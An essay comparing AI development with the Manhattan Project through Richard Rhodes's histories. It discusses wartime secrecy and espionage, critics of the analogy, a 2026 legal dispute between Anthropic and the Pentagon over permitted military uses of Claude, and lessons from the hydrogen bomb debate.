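Bohr believed that science had to be open and rise above national disputes. In 1944 he therefore proposed that the United States and Britain tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and bring the Soviets in as partners, to prevent an arms race. According to Ord, Roosevelt was persuaded, but Churchill rejected the idea out of hand. In September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret.

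The following June, a group of scientists in Chicago, chaired by the refugee physicist James Franck, made a related case. The Franck Report argued that secrecy could not preserve an American monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. The same month, a government panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi looked for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender, and reluctantly concluded that there wasn't one.

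Secrecy did achieve something early on. In 1940 Szilard persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on what turned out to be plutonium. He also persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite. Those measurements might have shown the Germans that they were wrong to reject graphite. But Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of their own, and the Germans apparently never noticed.

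Secrecy failed badly against spies. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists first saw it. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British, later passed on a detailed design of the plutonium bomb. The Americans also drew attention to a secret by deleting it from their official public history of the project. The version released in August 1945 contained a sentence about a problem that can shut down reactors. They cut it from the next version, and Soviet readers who compared the two texts line by line realised that it was important.

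Estimates differ on how much time the spies saved the Soviets. Ord says that people often estimate one to two years, and Barak takes a figure of two years from Rhodes. But when Patel asked Rhodes how much longer the Soviets would have needed without spies, he answered, "Probably not any longer." He explained that by 1947 they had their own design, half the weight of the American bomb and twice as powerful. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the programme, insisted on a copy of the American bomb because he knew that it worked.

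This shows that the Soviets could have built a bomb without Fuchs's drawings, but they may still have needed the earlier intelligence to build it as quickly. In March 1943 spies told them that a reactor could run on natural uranium and produce plutonium for a bomb, which they might otherwise have learned only in August 1945. Since fissile material was the main bottleneck, Rhodes's older estimate of two years is more convincing.

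The most valuable secret was that a bomb would work, and the United States revealed it by bombing Hiroshima. Stalin immediately expanded the Soviet bomb programme.

Secrecy kept useful people out of the discussion at home. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy, although Ord thinks they were doing much of the best thinking about it. Barak says the project was secret from the public but not from America's adversaries, and he believes Bohr was right to want more openness about the research in general. Ord agrees that, in hindsight, there was little to lose, because the Soviets already had the secrets. But Roosevelt and Churchill didn't know that, and Ord isn't sure Bohr's plan was wise given what they knew, or that it would have prevented the Cold War.

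Ord concludes that AI researchers have to work on safety and capability together. Some people have suggested building powerful systems first and working on safety just before they reach general intelligence, but he estimates that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within two months to two years. That would leave whoever is ahead little time to spend on safety.

Barak's distinction between general information and specific details is useful here too. The Soviets could not work out how to make plutonium explode just from knowing that the Americans had a bomb project. An AI company could likewise tell governments and rivals what its models can do, and which safety tests they have failed, without publishing its methods or the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

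## Where does the comparison with the Manhattan Project break down?

### Rhodes's own view of AI

In August 2026 Rhodes told Weinberg of The Information why he is less worried about AI than many of his admirers. He said he was first struck by "the moral panic side", the general sense that a new technology will destroy the world. He said preachers called coal the devil's excrement when the British began burning it in the seventeenth century, and people protested against cars in the twentieth. He thinks societies slowly place social, legal, moral and cultural controls on each technology until it becomes an ordinary human artefact. He is now writing a comic novel about robots who take over the world and are much stupider than the children left in it.

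He sounded more alarmed in May 2023, when he told Patel on the podcast that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy". He wanted laws to control it, and said that similar efforts with nuclear weapons had had some success. He added that people had no idea what was coming.

He probably didn't change his mind between the two interviews. The two views are compatible, since people can have foolish fears about a technology that still changes the world, and he held both in 2023. He told Walker that year that people were reacting to AI as they had once reacted to novels, films, comic books and television. But he also expected a hard century or two in which people would struggle to tell truth from lies.

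His argument is weak because it could also have been used to dismiss the atomic bomb. In 1939 anyone could have said that many earlier inventions had not ended civilisation. Rhodes also does not think the fear of nuclear war was a panic. When Walker asked how the world had avoided nuclear war, Rhodes answered "dumb luck", and counted some 13 occasions in the Cold War when a nuclear exchange was possible. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, three officers on a Soviet submarine had to agree before it could fire a nuclear torpedo. Two wanted to fire and one refused. Governments had put controls on the weapons by then, but by Rhodes's account the controls were not enough.

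Coal is also an awkward example. The preachers were wrong to link it to the devil, but burning it is now heating the planet, and Rhodes considers the warming serious enough to call for much more nuclear power.

Past false alarms should still lower our estimate of the risk. Suppose people had predicted that each of twenty technologies would destroy the world, and were wrong every time. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for such estimates, puts the chance that the next prediction is right at 1/(20 + 2), or about 4.5 per cent. That is far below Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", but few people would board an aircraft with a 4.5 per cent chance of crashing. The formula also treats comic books and hydrogen bombs as the same kind of case, and the record it relies on can only contain failed predictions, because nobody would survive to record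 a correct one.

Examining how the harm would happen is a better way to tell a panic from a warning. Rhodes told Walker about a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it made a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The judge asked some physicists, who said the machine had far too little energy to do that. AI researchers can't reassure people this way, because they have no calculation that shows what a much more capable model would do.

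Slow controls also depend on the technology developing slowly. Rhodes likes the work of Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist who found that a new source of energy takes about fifty years to reach a tenth of the market and another fifty to reach half. Lawmakers had decades to get used to coal, but Claude was writing all of Boris Cherny's code only about three years after ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

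### Companies, products and profit

In July 2023, Theodore Kim, a computer scientist at Yale, and Shelly Lesher, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse, attacked the comparison more bluntly in *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*. They accuse AI executives of borrowing the prestige of physics while misreading its history. They write that scientists and generals ran the bomb project, whereas venture capitalists and hedge fund managers are in charge of AI. They also distrust OpenAI's proposal for a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Critics say that agency consolidated the position of the nuclear superpowers, and an AI version could similarly entrench corporate monopolies.

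The Manhattan Project was run by the state, while private companies lead AI development, but this difference is smaller than it looks. Private companies built and ran most of the Manhattan Project's factories. DuPont, for example, built the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. In November 2025 the White House also launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to use AI to speed up scientific research, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's.

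DuPont made plutonium to the army's order and could sell it to nobody else, whereas frontier labs decide what to build and sell it to almost anyone. This difference matters most to people who want to stop or slow AI development. Truman could have ended the Manhattan Project with a single order, but a president who wanted to halt AI would need a law covering every American company and some way of dealing with foreign ones.

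AI also has many uses, unlike the bomb. The best reply to this objection is that fission had several uses too. Many of the bomb physicists hoped to build power reactors, and Kim and Lesher recall that Edward Teller's Project Plowshare proposed using hydrogen bombs to blast a harbour in Alaska and a canal through the Negev Desert. In 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, advised Truman on international control. It concluded that inspectors alone could not enforce a ban on military work, partly because countries had such strong reasons to develop atomic energy for both peaceful and military purposes, a difficulty that AI regulators also face.

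Countries have no commercial reason to use nuclear weapons, and they have not used them in war since 1945. Companies make money from an AI model only when people use it, so whatever keeps countries from using nuclear weapons will not keep companies from using AI.

Kim and Lesher are less convincing about another supposed difference. They quote a technologist who said that "nukes don't make stronger nukes", while AI systems can help make more powerful ones. They say this is wrong because a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one. But the technologist's point was about who does the research. People spent several years designing the hydrogen bomb, whereas Anthropic already uses Claude for part of its own research.

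Their main charge is that duty and patriotism drove the nuclear scientists, whereas AI is "the Manhattan Project of greed". Many of the refugees at Los Alamos were certainly not there for the money, and even DuPont agreed to a profit of one dollar. But public institutions have their own kind of greed. Rhodes told Walker that after the war the US Air Force realised that whoever chose the targets also determined how many bombs the country needed, and therefore how many bombers. By the early 1950s it controlled 47 per cent of the defence budget. The navy and the army then claimed that they needed nuclear weapons too.

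Motives are also a poor guide to danger, since a superintelligence that nobody can control would be as dangerous if patriots had built it. Profit matters more for how objectors are treated. Kim and Lesher compare Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance after he opposed the hydrogen bomb, with Google's Ethical AI team. Its members tried to publish a paper about the risks of ever-larger language models, and Google pushed them out over the following year on what Kim and Lesher call a flimsy procedural pretext. The comparison suggests a government and a company can treat inconvenient experts in much the same way.

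Kim and Lesher also dismissed AI as the next big Silicon Valley fad. That judgment looks worse now, because by 2026 the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers were in court over who could set the terms for using AI.

### Who controls the weapon?

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) imagines that a private company had built the atomic bomb. In mid-1945, with a bloody invasion of Japan ahead, Oppenheimer calls Truman on behalf of the McBombalds Corporation, a venture-backed maker of fast food and weapons. The company has just tested a nuclear weapon and has two more ready. Truman offers to buy both.

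Oppenheimer then explains that the company won't allow its bombs to be used on Japanese cities, but would hold a demonstration somewhere uninhabited. It will also ship a bomb with a kill switch that disarms it over any populated area. McBombalds keeps its own arsenal, with kill switches it can turn off, and Oppenheimer assures Truman that the company's executives can be trusted.

Torenberg says the right response isn't obvious, but he thinks this is the world we live in if Anthropic is right about AI. In that world, he argues, people can no longer choose whether to build such a weapon, only whom to trust with it, and anyone who objects to the government having that power must explain why somebody else deserves it. He concludes that "America is all we have". Torenberg writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and defence companies, so his employer has an interest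 in how the government treats those companies' competitors.

Torenberg's scenario exposes a tension in Anthropic's position. A company that compares its product to nuclear weapons can't easily insist that control over it is an ordinary matter of private property. But he makes the company's terms sound absurd by attributing them to a hamburger chain. The Franck Report proposed the same kind of demonstration, and a reader who agrees with it may regret that the scientists had nothing to bargain with.

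Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains that the dispute arose because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

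In February and March 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

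On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That argument is close to Torenberg's worry about the kill switch.

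On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two sides disagree about what a supplier may refuse. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, criticises the August ruling and argues that the military faces serious uncertainty when it depends on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic's lawyer's answer, reported in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), is that the government can simply not buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs.

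That answer works as long as other companies sell something comparable. Truman had no other supplier for an atomic bomb, but the Pentagon can buy models from Anthropic's competitors. If one lab gets far ahead of the rest, Torenberg's scenario will become much more realistic.

The government's remedy doesn't fit Torenberg's scenario either. The designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, but it doesn't give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude or take the model away from Anthropic. The equivalent would be Truman forbidding the army to buy the bombs while leaving McBombalds with its arsenal. A government that believed Claude was equivalent to an atomic bomb would hardly leave it in Anthropic's hands.

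Torenberg also treats "the government" as a single decision-maker, but it includes judges who disagree with one another and a Congress that could settle by law whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back.

### What the book leaves out

A reader who knew the Manhattan Project only from Rhodes's book might be surprised that a dispute about AI depended on a procurement law. The historian Barton Hacker, reviewing the book in 1990, praised it as hard to put down but found no "sustained attention to the institutional shaping and constraint of events". In the book, a Rockefeller grant or a Nobel Prize turns up just when a scientist needs to study in Berlin or escape from fascism, as if such awards were natural phenomena. The book often makes the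 project seem like a clash between a physicist and a soldier, though it was comparable in size to the prewar American car industry. Hacker noticed that Rhodes spends many more pages on experiments than on building the plants.

Another historian, Barton Bernstein, called the book "historical journalism on a grand scale" in 1990. He complained, though, that Rhodes's storytelling sometimes neglects analysis and "sacrifices the important to the vivid", and that it encourages an uncritical use of sources. But Robert Seidel, writing the same year, thought that Rhodes had used reliable sources critically and that one could ask little more of a professional history.

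Hacker's criticism matters more for AI. Rhodes's readers at the labs compare themselves and one another to Szilard and Oppenheimer, and hardly ever to the managers at DuPont. This is natural, since the scientists are the ones Rhodes brings to life, but it encourages readers to think the future depends mainly on the character of a few brilliant people. Amodei's preference for checks and balances over larger-than-life personalities is a sensible correction, and it owes little to Rhodes's storytelling.

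### Would a later book fit better?

Burget (2025), in *Notes on Dark Sun (The Making of the Hydrogen Bomb)*, finds more that applies to the present in Rhodes's sequel than in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. By 1945 physicists had already created a powerful technology with civilian and military uses, and the question was how far to scale it up. Kim and Lesher similarly say that AI executives resemble Teller, the hydrogen bomb's leading promoter, more than Oppenheimer.

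*Dark Sun* also describes a proposal for control that governments seriously considered. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee wanted an international agency to own all fissile material, from the mine onwards, and release it to countries for peaceful use. Truman gave the plan to the financier Bernard Baruch, who added punishments for violators, removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, and let the United States keep its bombs until controls on everyone else were working. The Soviet Union rejected this and proposed immediate disarmament, which would have required the Americans to disarm first.

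In September 1949, the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test. The government's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, met to consider a hydrogen bomb, which might release 100 to 1,000 times more energy than an atomic bomb. They advised unanimously against an all-out effort to build one. Six of the eight argued that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate with and could set an example by holding back. Fermi and Rabi went further and called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

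The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the country would be in an intolerable position if an enemy had the hydrogen bomb and the United States did not. In January 1950 Truman cut short the discussion and approved the work. One of his aides later said Truman had made up his mind from the beginning. Nobody yet knew how to make the weapon, and Rabi never forgave Truman for announcing it.

American officials overestimated the Soviet Union, as they had Germany. One general calculated that the Soviet stockpile might equal America's, but at the end of 1950 the Soviets had five bombs and the Americans had 298.

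Oppenheimer changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb in 1951, after the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and Teller found a design that would work. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said. This puzzles Burget because Oppenheimer's earlier objections had been strategic and moral, and a better design did not resolve them. AI developers may also feel tempted to build something because it is technically appealing.

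A ban on dangerous AI models may be harder to verify than a ban on hydrogen bomb tests would have been. In 1952 Vannevar Bush proposed postponing the first test and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban such tests. He argued that the ban would enforce itself because other countries would immediately detect an explosion. By contrast, a company or government can train a dangerous model in a data centre that looks like any other. Burget also wonders why anyone should have expected Truman to prefer the scientists' advice on strategy to that of the Joint Chiefs.

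The case for *Arsenals of Folly*, on the later arms race, is weaker. Even *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, by a governance specialist, calls the book "probably less applicable" than the earlier volumes, because it deals mostly with a time when nuclear weapons were decades old. The notes also question some of Rhodes's evidence, such as an estimate he repeats that a dollar of domestic investment adds 20 to 25 cents to production every year forever, a far higher return than history supports.

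Still, the later volumes contain more of what Hacker found lacking in the first. In *Dark Sun*, Rhodes quotes the political scientist Miroslav Nincic, who found that American and Soviet military spending were only weakly linked, and that elections, industrial lobbying and rivalry between the armed services did more to drive American spending. If the AI race works the same way, it could continue for the sake of investors and budgets even after a rival slowed down.

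*Arsenals of Folly* begins with Chernobyl, in what may be Rhodes's most useful chapter for a company that tests the safety of its own models. Soviet industry could not make the protective casings that Western reactors had, so officials falsified the estimates of accident risk, even those taught to engineering students. The Soviet Union had at least 13 serious reactor accidents before Chernobyl.
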